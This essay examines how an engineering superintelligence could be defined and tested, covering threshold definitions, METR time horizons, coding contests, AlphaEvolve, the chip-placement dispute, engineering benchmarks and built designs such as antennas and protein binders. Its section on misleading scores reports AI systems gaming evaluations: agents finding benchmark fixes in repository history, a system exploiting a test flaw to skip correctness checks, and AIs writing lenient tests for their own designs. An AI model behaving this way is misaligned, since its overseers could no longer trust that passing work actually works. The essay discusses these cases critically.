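Genewein and colleagues set one of the highest thresholds. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The fixed date keeps the human standard from rising. It also closes a loophole, because experts with no limit on tools or time could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also sets the threshold above what large groups of top experts could do together, but does not specify how many experts or how long they have.

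Genewein and colleagues wrote their threshold for general systems, which have to pass it in virtually all domains. An engineering system would have to pass it only on engineering problems, but few of those are big enough for this threshold to be useful. If 20,000 experts spent ten years designing a bracket, they would probably get so close to the best possible design that no system could beat theirs by much. The threshold makes more sense for something like a fusion power plant, where even a group that large might fail. Since nobody can assemble such a group for a test, testers would have to rely on what large companies and research programmes have achieved.

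The 2010 date also causes trouble in engineering. Bridge designers had much the same steel and concrete in 2010 as they do today, but chip designers could not have made a chip for a factory process that did not exist yet. Part of the AI's lead would then come from sixteen years of progress in manufacturing. Giving both sides the ordinary software and materials of the test year, and barring the human side from using advanced AI, would be fairer and would close the loophole just as well. The tenfold speed requirement would also have to exclude physical tests, which take as long as ever.

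Genewein and colleagues also consider a test they call "human obsolescence", which a system passes if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They decided not to use it as their definition, partly because it could be much harder to pass. A system may be far better than any human group and still benefit from one good suggestion.

For engineering, though, this test is attractive because it could be run. The system would do half of a set of design jobs alone and the other half with a team of specialists. If independent judges found no difference between the two sets of results, the specialists would have added nothing. The client would have to be left out of the human group, because a flying school that wants a training aircraft still has to say what it wants, and needing to be told this doesn't make the system weak at engineering. Genewein and colleagues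 similarly write that people would still have to use the system to get results they find worthwhile. The jobs must also be hard enough. If the system alone finds the best possible bracket, no team could improve it, so the specialists would look obsolete even if any competent engineer could have found the same bracket.

### Twice the gap

The AI Futures Project defines an artificial superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also has a version for AI research alone, which compares a system with the top and median researchers at a single AI company. An engineering version could use the top and median engineers in each branch.

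Suppose the median engineer scores 50 points on a design test and the best engineer scores 80. The gap is 30 points, twice the gap is 60, and the threshold is 80 + 60 = 140. If the test has a maximum of 100, no system can reach the threshold.

In general, the threshold is three times the best score minus twice the median score, so it magnifies errors in the human baseline. If the best engineer was tired and scored 70 instead of 80, the threshold falls from 140 to 110. If the median was measured 10 points too low, the threshold rises from 140 to 160. Oddly, this means that a weaker profession makes superintelligence harder to reach. The AI Futures Project noticed that the rule depends on who enters a profession, so it defines its "median professional" as a hypothetical person, the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, after professional training in the task.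 For a selective field such as aerospace engineering, this would probably lower the median and raise the threshold.

The rule can produce an impossible target when testers measure time. Suppose the median engineer needs 100 hours for a design and the best engineer needs 25. The gap is 75 hours and twice the gap is 150, so the system would have to finish in 25 − 150 = −125 hours. Measuring the gap as a ratio avoids this problem. The best engineer is four times as fast as the median. Twice that gap means applying the factor of four twice, so the system must be 16 times as fast as the best engineer and finish in 25 / 16, or about 1.6 hours.

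A third reading of the same data uses the number of designs completed in 100 hours. The median engineer completes one and the best completes four. The gap is three designs, so the threshold is 4 + 6 = 10 designs, or 10 hours each. A system that takes 5 hours per design passes on this reading but fails on the other two.

| What the tester compares | Median engineer | Best engineer | Threshold | Verdict on a system that takes 5 hours |
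| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours per design | 100 | 25 | −125 hours | fails, as every system must |
| Designs per 100 hours | 1 | 4 | 10 designs, or 10 hours each | passes |
| Ratio of speeds | 1 | 4 times the median | 16 times the best, or about 1.6 hours each | fails |

Everyone in this example agrees on what the engineers and the system did. The ratio seems the best choice for time and cost, since it never requires a negative number and gives the same answer whether the tester records hours per design or designs per hour. But it doesn't measure skill. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance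 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The AI Futures Project tried to avoid this problem in its version for AI research by measuring the gaps in standard deviations. It imagines an unlimited number of researchers like those at the company, finds the system's percentile among them, and converts that percentile into a distance from the median on a bell curve. If the best person is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the threshold is about 9.3. About one person in 10²⁰ would reach that level, and 10²⁰ is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. The method gives a definite number, but no record of real engineers can show how good such a person would be.

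*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that comparing gaps, as the rule does, requires an interval scale, on which each unit stands for the same amount everywhere, like a degree Celsius. Saying that one thing is twice as much as another also requires a true zero, as on the Kelvin scale. Test scores rarely meet even the first condition. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not necessarily 50 percent better.

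Engineers have an advantage here because they often care about kilograms, watts and money, which have a true zero. If a satellite owner pays for launch by weight, cutting twice as many kilograms from a part saves twice as much money. But Lewis warns that a good scale for one quantity need not be a good scale for the ability behind it. The great footballer Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast as ordinary professionals. Similarly, we can measure how much weight a designer saved on a gearbox, but "twice as good at designing gearboxes" may have no definite meaning.

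### Winning nearly always

When designs have no common measure, testers can ask judges to choose between pairs of them. Chess players' results are also a series of wins and losses, and the Elo system turns those into ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

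As Lewis points out, these odds have a true zero, so one player's odds can meaningfully be called double another's. In chess, the odds come close to measuring ability, since a good player is more or less someone who wins games. But a model that beats another at programming contests 99.9 percent of the time is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

In engineering, there can be an extreme difference between how often a system beats the best human and by how much. A system that always designs a bracket one percent lighter than the best human's would win every time if the judges weigh accurately, and its estimated rating would climb for as long as the contest went on. A second system might fail in seven attempts out of ten but halve the weight in the other three. Its expected score against the human would be 0.3, which puts it about 147 rating points below. Yet a client who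 can test ten of its brackets has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one that weighs half as much as the human's. The first system is superhuman by a tiny margin, and the second has a far better claim to being vastly superhuman, at least for brackets. The first would be more useful for a bridge, because nobody can build ten bridges and keep the best.

A high rating mostly shows consistency. Lewis makes this point about chess programs, which no longer lose to people, partly because they find moves that people miss, but mainly because high-level games are lost through clear mistakes and the programs do not make any. Lewis is therefore reluctant to call them a million times better at chess. Avoiding mistakes matters more in engineering than in chess, because a mistake can kill people, but it is a different achievement from producing a design that no human team would have reached.

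The best chess programs also draw against each other so often that tournament organisers start games from unbalanced positions to show which is stronger. In an ordinary game, both programs play so close to perfectly that extra skill rarely changes the result.

### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between the best human result and the best possible result. It limits how far any system can surpass the best human result in quality, and for some engineering problems it is very small.

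Error-correcting codes are the clearest case of a technology that engineers have already brought close to its theoretical limit. These codes add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that bandwidth, signal power and noise level set a maximum rate for sending information reliably. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues described a family of codes that in theory need only 0.0045 decibels more power than Shannon's limit, so an engineering superintelligence could reduce the power needed by at most about 0.1 percent.

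A superintelligence could still outperform human engineers in other ways. It might find an equally good code in minutes instead of years, or a decoder that costs a tenth as much. It might also find good codes for more cases, such as phone calls. Chung and colleagues' codes get that close to the limit only with very long blocks of data, which would make the receiver on a call wait too long.

Wind turbines have a similar limit. By Betz's law, an open rotor can capture at most about 59.3 percent of the energy in the wind that would otherwise pass through its area. If the best team's rotor captures 47 percent, no system can improve on it by more than about a quarter. If the median team's rotor captures 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's rule would require 47 + 14 = 61 percent, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a general superintelligence is still subject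 to physical and mathematical limits. A threshold that ignores those limits can therefore rule out a perfect engineer.

Yudkowsky's scale counts optimal performance as good enough on problems where nobody can do better. A system can therefore be a general superintelligence even though it can't beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. Bostrom's wording for engineering is stricter, because a system that only ties with people at the best possible result does not outperform them. The simplest solution is to require a system to match the best possible result on such problems and to exceed the quality of people's work on others.

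A more broadly defined problem usually leaves more room for improvement. The client for a wind turbine wants cheap electricity, and Betz's law does not limit how cheaply the tower can be built, installed or repaired. Shannon's limit applies to a given channel, but a phone company can add antennas and put its masts closer together. A system that only improves the part it is given will run into limits that a better engineer would avoid by changing the problem.

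For most engineering work, nobody knows the limit on performance. People may be far below it, particularly if, as Simon thought, they stop at a result that is good enough. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) argues more generally that such a limit need not be near the human level. Its example is political forecasting, where uncertainty grows quickly with time. The best amateur forecasters in a large tournament still predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

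A tester can get a rough idea of the room for improvement by giving good engineers more time and money. In the invented gearbox example, the saving went from 6 to 15 to 22 percent as the effort grew, which suggests that more was available. If ten times the effort had added only half a percent, the design might have been near its limit or the engineers might have run out of ideas, and it would be hard to tell which from the results alone. Propeller aircraft were approaching a real speed limit when the first jets flew, but that limit came from the propellers, and jets were able to exceed it.

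## Tests that a computer can score: software, chips and code optimisation

Most of the evidence that AI systems can beat skilled engineers comes from software and chip design. In these fields a computer can score a candidate design within minutes, while a bridge takes years to build. A computer can run and time a new sorting routine and check its output in a few seconds, and it can simulate a circuit long before anyone makes the chip.

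Quick scores help AI developers both during training and afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of problems, and the training software adjusts it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The finished system can then write hundreds of candidate programs for one job and keep the fastest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found signs of acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

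Chip designers have simulators too, but AI systems have fewer chip designs than programs to learn from. Programmers have published billions of lines of code, along with bug reports and tests. Lee and colleagues point out that most chip designs are covered by confidentiality agreements and stored in formats that vary between vendors. This probably helps explain why the results in software are much stronger.

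### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of software skill are METR's time horizons. To estimate one, METR turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and a program that lets it act over many steps. The agent makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Software scores the attempts and flags any in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers then check those. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, P, from the time people need for a task, t:

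P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half for any k. A system with a horizon of 27 hours and a k of 1 should complete a 54-hour task one time in three and a 3-hour task nine times in ten. A client who needs an 80 percent chance of success can give it tasks of up to about 7 hours.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The chance of success on a particular 27-hour task may also be well above or below even. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

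By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the collection was nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems completed almost everything in it. In May METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks is expensive because timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of work.

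METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in the year, had calculated the same tenfold rate, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets, but the November figures show no slowdown.

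On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. This is some of the best evidence that models can outperform competent professionals at software. But METR's contractors tend to be early in their careers, so the result doesn't show that the models are far ahead of the best engineers.

ErnestScribbler points out that METR may also have distorted the trend by giving harder tasks to stronger people, though the reanalysis could not test this. If so, those people would have finished sooner than the usual contractors, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth in horizons would be even faster.

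The models do worse on tasks that require more judgement. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Designing a test resembles the early stages of an engineering project, when the team has to decide what is worth building. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but success on the coding tasks doesn't guarantee success on them.

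Horizons may also look much shorter in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may arise because Naam converted the METR-based figures from a separate index of AI ability, and because METR's contractors take longer over a task than experienced employees would. These differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 33. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people assess the work as a whole than when automatic tests do.

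A small trial at Epoch AI also suggests that high benchmark scores overstate usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The tasks came from a research office, so they are only indirect evidence about engineering.

### Contests against top programmers

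In 2026 an AI system outscored every human contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school pupils. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron model, scored 535.4 out of 600. The best pupil scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the pupils.

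Results on the previous year's problems show how much it helps to have a score while working. A smaller Nemotron model scored 130 points before special training and 291 after it. Ginsburg's team then added a procedure that writes many different solutions, tests them and revises them based on the results. This raised the score to 468, a larger gain than the training had produced.

In 2026 the system scored about 7 percent higher than the best pupil. A perfect score would have been only 20 percent higher than the pupil's, so the contest could not have shown a vast lead. The problems are also small puzzles with exact answers, and the contestants are very talented teenagers who have not worked as engineers.

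ISUCON, a Japanese contest, is closer to an engineering job. Teams get eight hours to make a slow web service as fast as possible, and a program that imitates users scores the result. The 2026 service was a photo-sharing network with users on three continents, and it initially ran on five servers with different roles. The organisers put no limits on AI. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026), who helped set the problem, writes that they also built in more complications than usual because they expected teams with AI to cope.

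*ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026) reports that in the top-scoring entry, Anthropic's Claude Code ran for all eight hours without human help. Other teams also used Claude Code and similar tools, so the unattended agent beat people who had AI assistance, which is a harder test than most comparisons with unaided people. But the entrant, a former chief technology officer, had spent more than three months preparing the agent's instructions and tools and trying them on past problems. That preparation took skilled engineering, and laiso considers it the real reason for the win.

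The winning design dropped the database, kept the data in every server's memory, and computed slow image checks in advance. As laiso points out, these are fairly classic solutions. Good human engineers already knew them, so the agent seems to have won by working thoroughly and fast.

A third contest tests software that chip companies depend on. A SAT solver determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions, and chip designers use such solvers to check circuits. In 2026 the annual SAT Competition added a track for solvers tuned by AI. To win, an entry had to outperform the best solver made without AI. A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won one category, according to *LLM For Algorithm Design* by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026). The team's AI agents rewrote and tested solver code on a large computing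 cluster, using knowledge supplied by human experts. The solver they had to beat was strong, because people have been improving solvers for this contest for more than twenty years. However, a small margin was enough to win, and the winning entry was the work of both people and AI.

Some experienced programmers now say AI outperforms them at part of their work. One is George Hotz, who leads development of the machine-learning library tinygrad. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, written as geohot (2026), he says GPT-6.2 Astra often writes better short pieces of code than he does, and a Gemini model beats him at writing kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip. He adds that a group of Claude models built a server that performs better than any he could build in a reasonable amount of time. This is one person's impression, but his standard is higher than that of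 most contractors.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

The contests use artificial problems, but Google has used AI to improve code and circuits that its business relies on. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them. An engineer supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Language models suggest changes, and a computer runs and scores each new version. Based on the scores, the system stores promising versions and shows some of them to the language models, asking for further improvements.

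AlphaEvolve was set to work on a kernel that multiplies large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The chip has to cut each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the size that made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the engineers' rule. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another important kernel, by about 32 percent. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

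AlphaEvolve achieved a more modest result in circuit design, where it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly and included the change in an upcoming model of the chip. Google's paper gives no percentage for the saving, and it reports that standard design software, which runs at a later stage, independently found the same improvement.

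These results are valuable at Google's scale, and AlphaEvolve was competing with good engineers working on code that mattered a great deal to their employer. Still, a human team with a few more months might have found some of the same improvements. Google says AlphaEvolve cut the time to optimise a kernel from months to days, so its clearest advantage over people is speed.

### The dispute over chip placement

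Google's other well-known chip result led to a long argument over whether its AI was better than ordinary software. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a neural network that places a chip's memory blocks one at a time. Other software fills in the smaller parts, and the network receives a reward based on estimated wire length and crowding. After training on earlier designs, the system produced layouts in under six hours. The team rated them as equal to or better than those of human experts in power, speed and area.

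A separate group at Google that included Satrajit Chatterjee objected in 2022 that simulated annealing did at least as well with less computing. In this technique from the 1980s, a program makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes keeps a worse layout, but less often as the search goes on.

In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to replicate the method. They rebuilt the parts that Google had not released and ran it on public test designs, where simulated annealing and commercial software usually beat it. Kahng also retracted a commentary that year in which he had praised the original paper for *Nature*. Igor Markov, who worked for a company that sells chip-design software, collected these and other objections in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024.

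Goldie, Mirhoseini and their Google colleague Jeff Dean replied in November 2024 that the San Diego team had not run the same method. They said the team had skipped the practice on earlier designs, used about a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training too soon and tested on older manufacturing technology. *Nature* had investigated the paper and let it stand with an addendum. Google also reported that it had used the system, now named AlphaChip, in three generations of its AI chips. In the latest, AlphaChip placed 25 blocks, and the wires were on average 6.2 percent shorter than in the human experts' layouts.

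That exchange left the two sides with conflicting results. Google's best evidence comes from its own chips, whose designs outsiders cannot inspect, while the critics' evidence comes from public designs that Google considers unrepresentative. Both sides could accept a test on a recent industrial chip, run by a third party with the full training procedure and the same computing budget for every method.

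By Google's account, AlphaChip is better than people at placing blocks, but only by a few percent. If the critics are right, it may still beat people, but so does a much older technique that nobody would call intelligent. An AI system therefore needs to be compared with the best conventional software as well as with the best people.

### Engineering design outside software

AI systems do much worse on design tests from other branches of engineering, even when a computer can score them. EngDesign, a benchmark from 2025, covers nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and antennas. The system submits a design, and simulation software checks whether it performs as required. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) used the benchmark to test an agent that works directly in the engineering program MATLAB. It left out nine problems that can't be scored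 without closed-source simulators, leaving 92.

Several successors appeared in the autumn of 2026. *EngiWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can operate the programs that engineers use for drawing parts, planning manufacture or designing circuits. *SimuVerity* (2026) requires working models in Simulink, a program for simulating machines and their controllers, and tests each one in four kinds of scenario. *PLE* (2026) sets whole jobs that a client might pay for. An agent has to read a project's documents, apply the legal codes, keep costs down and produce a design package that a licensed reviewer would sign. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) has 16 design tasks and 10 in which the agent reimplements existing work.

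| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *EngiWorld* | 1,301 tasks in 26 engineering programs | 44.7 out of 100 |
| *SimuVerity* | 101 simulation models in ten fields | 42.86 |
| *PLE* | 85 electrical, civil, structural and mechanical jobs | 50.6 percent |
| *PhysDesignBench* | 26 physics engineering tasks | 0.474 on average, with 5 tasks passed |

These scores measure how much of the work the systems got right, not how they compare with people. Practising engineers wrote tasks for *PLE* as realistic paid jobs, so a good engineer would presumably do well on those in their own field, given enough time. The best AI configuration spent an average of 63 minutes per task, but a fair comparison might have to give people days.

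An average score can also make a system look more useful than it is. In *PhysDesignBench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 design tasks, but only two met the engineering requirements. Its average score was 0.474, compared with 0.397 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 0.395 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but each model passed five of the 26 tasks. Astra presumably came closer on the tasks it failed, which matters for predicting progress, but a client can't use a design that almost meets its specification.

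Some of the weakness may be in operating the tools. In *EngiWorld*, every model did worse with a program's windows and menus than with typed commands. Better software access might therefore raise the scores quickly without any improvement in engineering judgement. But an engineer who can't use the standard tools is seriously handicapped, and none of these results comes close to showing superhuman ability to design physical things.

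### How a high score can mislead

Low scores like these may not last. *PLE* reports that leading agents have already saturated most earlier engineering benchmarks, which consist of textbook questions, single uses of a tool or toy design problems. Once several systems score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer show which is best or how far any of them exceeds people. It still shows that they can do its tasks, but the tasks in engineering benchmarks have often been much easier than an engineer's job.

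A system can also score well because it has seen the answers. SWE-bench, a widely used software test, consists of real bugs from public projects, so a model may have been trained on the fixes. In 2025 researchers also found that some copies of the projects still contained later versions of the code, and that a few agents had searched the history and found the fixes there. Using new problems avoids this. One reason to trust the olympiad result is that the system attempted the problems during the contest itself.

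Mistakes in a simulator can be worse than leaked answers, because a search for high scores tends to find such mistakes. In the 1990s the computer scientist Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design controllers for a system that brakes landing aircraft. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, recounts that some controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. These controllers received perfect scores for a gentle stop, although they would have torn a real aircraft apart.

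Much the same happened with kernels in 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made some of them 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of these kernels gave wrong results, and the company acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing program to avoid the correctness check. AI systems have also tried to find out how a test is scored. AlphaEvolve's improvements are more credible partly because Google put them to use, and a kernel that didn't do its computation would soon have caused problems.

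The risk grows when an AI writes both the design and the test. Lee and colleagues report many cases of this in chip design, where good practice is to keep the two jobs separate. If an AI misreads a specification to mean that a memory should clear itself after every use, it may design the memory that way and then write a test that gives the design a perfect score. An update can fix such a mistake in software, but a company that finds it in a finished chip may have to manufacture the chip again.

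Reference solutions can also mislead testers when a benchmark compares a system's answer with an expert's. Many benchmarks do this because it is easier than measuring whether the answer works. *SimuVerity* also measures how a simulation model performs, so it can detect models that match the reference but perform poorly as engineering. An excellent design that looks nothing like the expert's could also lose points, so a benchmark that relies on this comparison could miss superhuman ability.

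Even a flawless test covers only the requirements written into it. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) gives the example of a limit on how often a program retries a failed request. The code shows the limit but may not show the reason for it, such as an agreement with another team. An AI that raises the limit could make the program faster, pass every test and break the agreement. Written instructions help only while they are accurate. Gholinejad found that nearly half of a sample of 452 popular public software projects contained a file of guidance for AI agents. In the median file that named locations in the project, between 9.5 and 22 percent of those locations no longer existed.

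The choice of tasks also biases the results. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. These features make sense for a test, but most engineering work lacks them. Suppose that a computer can score 40 percent of an engineer's work, and that an AI system succeeds on 95 percent of that part but only 30 percent of the rest. The system would score 95 percent on a benchmark of the scorable tasks but succeed on only 56 percent of the whole job. Reinforcement learning could widen this gap, because developers can most easily train a system on the same tasks that a benchmark can include.

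## Tests in which the design is built

When a workshop builds a design, the result depends on many things that simulators usually leave out, such as the small error in every part. Suppose ten metal plates, each 10 mm thick, have to fit into a slot 100.5 mm wide, and the drawing allows each plate to be up to 0.1 mm too thick or too thin. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the stack is rarely off by more than about 0.3 mm. But if a worn cutter makes every plate 0.08 mm too thick, the stack measures 100.8 mm and doesn't fit, even though every plate passes inspection.

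Metal varies from batch to batch, and 3D-printed parts can contain tiny holes. Whoever assembles the machine may trap a wire under a cover, and the final bill may be twice the estimate. Above all, a simulation contains only the physics that its programmers put in. A model of a jet engine's airflow that treats the rotor as rigid can't show that the rotor will expand in the heat and scrape its housing.

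A design that works once built is therefore much better evidence of engineering skill than a high score from a simulator. Several machine-made designs have reached this stage, though people did a good deal of the work in every case.

### An antenna for three small satellites

In 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three 25-kilogram satellites that carried the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Linden, Hornby and colleagues designed its antenna with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with many random designs and repeatedly varies and recombines the best of them. Each candidate was a set of instructions for building a wire shape, such as going forward by some length or turning by some angle. A simulator calculated how the antenna would perform, and the program tried to make this score as small as possible:

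F = reflection × gain error × weak directions

The first term grows when the antenna reflects power back towards the transmitter. The second grows when the signal falls short of its target strength, and the third grows with the number of directions in which the signal is below the required minimum.

Engineers chose the general type of antenna and wrote the score. They also made changes that the search could not make on its own. Branching wires were hard to make precisely enough, so the engineers restricted the final search to wires without branches. When NASA moved the satellites to a lower orbit, the original four-armed design became useless because it sent no signal straight up. The team switched to a single arm, rewrote the score, and had a new antenna in less than a month.

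NASA had also hired a contractor to design an antenna for the same mission by conventional methods, so the two designs could be compared. Each satellite carries two antennas. On a mock-up, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38 percent efficiency, one of each kind achieved 80 percent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 percent. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, while the contractor's took about five.

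Two years later, in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) more cautiously called their antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. Even on the more favourable figures, the search beat one contractor at designing one small part. Efficiency can't exceed 100 percent, so no later designer could beat the evolved pair on this measure by more than about 8 percent.

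### Radio chips and a rocket engine

Researchers have since applied similar searches to the metal shapes that guide and filter signals on radio-frequency chips. They divide a small area into a grid and use a program to choose which squares to fill with metal. A grid of 20 by 20 squares allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns, far too many to simulate, so they train a neural network on simulated examples to predict quickly how each new pattern will behave. The resulting shapes often look like random blots, whereas human designers usually start from a few regular forms, such as coils and straight lines.

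Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has built and measured amplifiers designed this way. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on generating such circuits, cites one that covers 30 to 94 gigahertz, a wide range for one amplifier, and a later set between 30 and 120 gigahertz. Papers in this field usually compare a new chip with chips that other groups have published. Those groups often had different requirements and used different manufacturing processes, so it is hard to say how much of any lead comes from the design method.

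People also do some of the engineering in such work. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) thanks the manufacturer GlobalFoundries for access to its process design kit, one researcher for the framework behind the search, and another for the simulation procedure and the design targets, so a person had decided what the parts should do before the search began.

Machine designs can help with manufacturing as well as performance. In *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to generate radio filters for circuit boards, and then built two of them. One replaced a conventional filter whose gaps broke the fabrication rules. The model designed the other from the required signal behaviour alone. The model generates candidates in seconds, and their predicted behaviour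 came within about 0.8 decibels of the target on average. However, those predictions come from a second neural network, and two finished boards are a small sample.

A rocket engine is a much harsher test. In June 2024 LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, fired an engine whose shape came from its program Noyron. Noyron is closer to a very large collection of engineering rules than to a chatbot. LEAP 71's engineers wrote in the physics and design rules, and the program worked out the complete geometry, including the cooling channels, from a specification. Other companies printed the engine in a copper alloy and ran the test stand. The engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and produced about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift half a tonne.

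LEAP 71 compared the few weeks this took with the months or years engineers normally need. But no human team designed an engine for the same specification, so the test can't show whether Noyron's engine was better or worse than a good engineer's. It mainly shows that engineers who understand a type of machine well can automate much of its design.

### Proteins

The largest tests of built designs so far have used proteins, which laboratories can make in the hundreds. The usual task is to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target, and success is easy to define because a design either binds or doesn't.

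OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports lab results for proteins designed with its general-purpose models to bind to specific targets. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, and the protein company Onava worked with OpenAI on the laboratory tests. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets, with at least one success on each of the five targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), contrasts this rate with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program.

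The research organisation Biohub reports hit rates of 36 to 88 percent for small binders designed with its own specialised model. The comparison with OpenAI's models is loose, because one or two difficult targets can change a hit rate a great deal. OpenAI's models did better when they started from a protein that already worked. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound.

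A hit rate of 11 percent is useful because a failed protein costs little. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of working, a client who orders 20 has about a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

Anthropic ran a test in August 2026 that comes closer to a contest with people. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models designed binders in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. The models researched each target, chose where the binder should attach, ran open-source design programs and ranked their own designs. Two outside laboratories made and measured the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the typical rate at 10 to 15 percent.

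The best evidence concerns RBX1, a protein that had recently been the target of an open design competition. Nine of the entrants' 245 designs had bound it, and 28 of Claude's 90 did. One of the laboratories also remade the winning design and measured it on the same plate as Claude's. Scientists measure binding strength by the concentration at which half the target is occupied, so a lower figure means tighter binding. That concentration was 45 nanomolar for the winner and 3.9 for Claude's best design, so Claude's bound more than eleven times as tightly.

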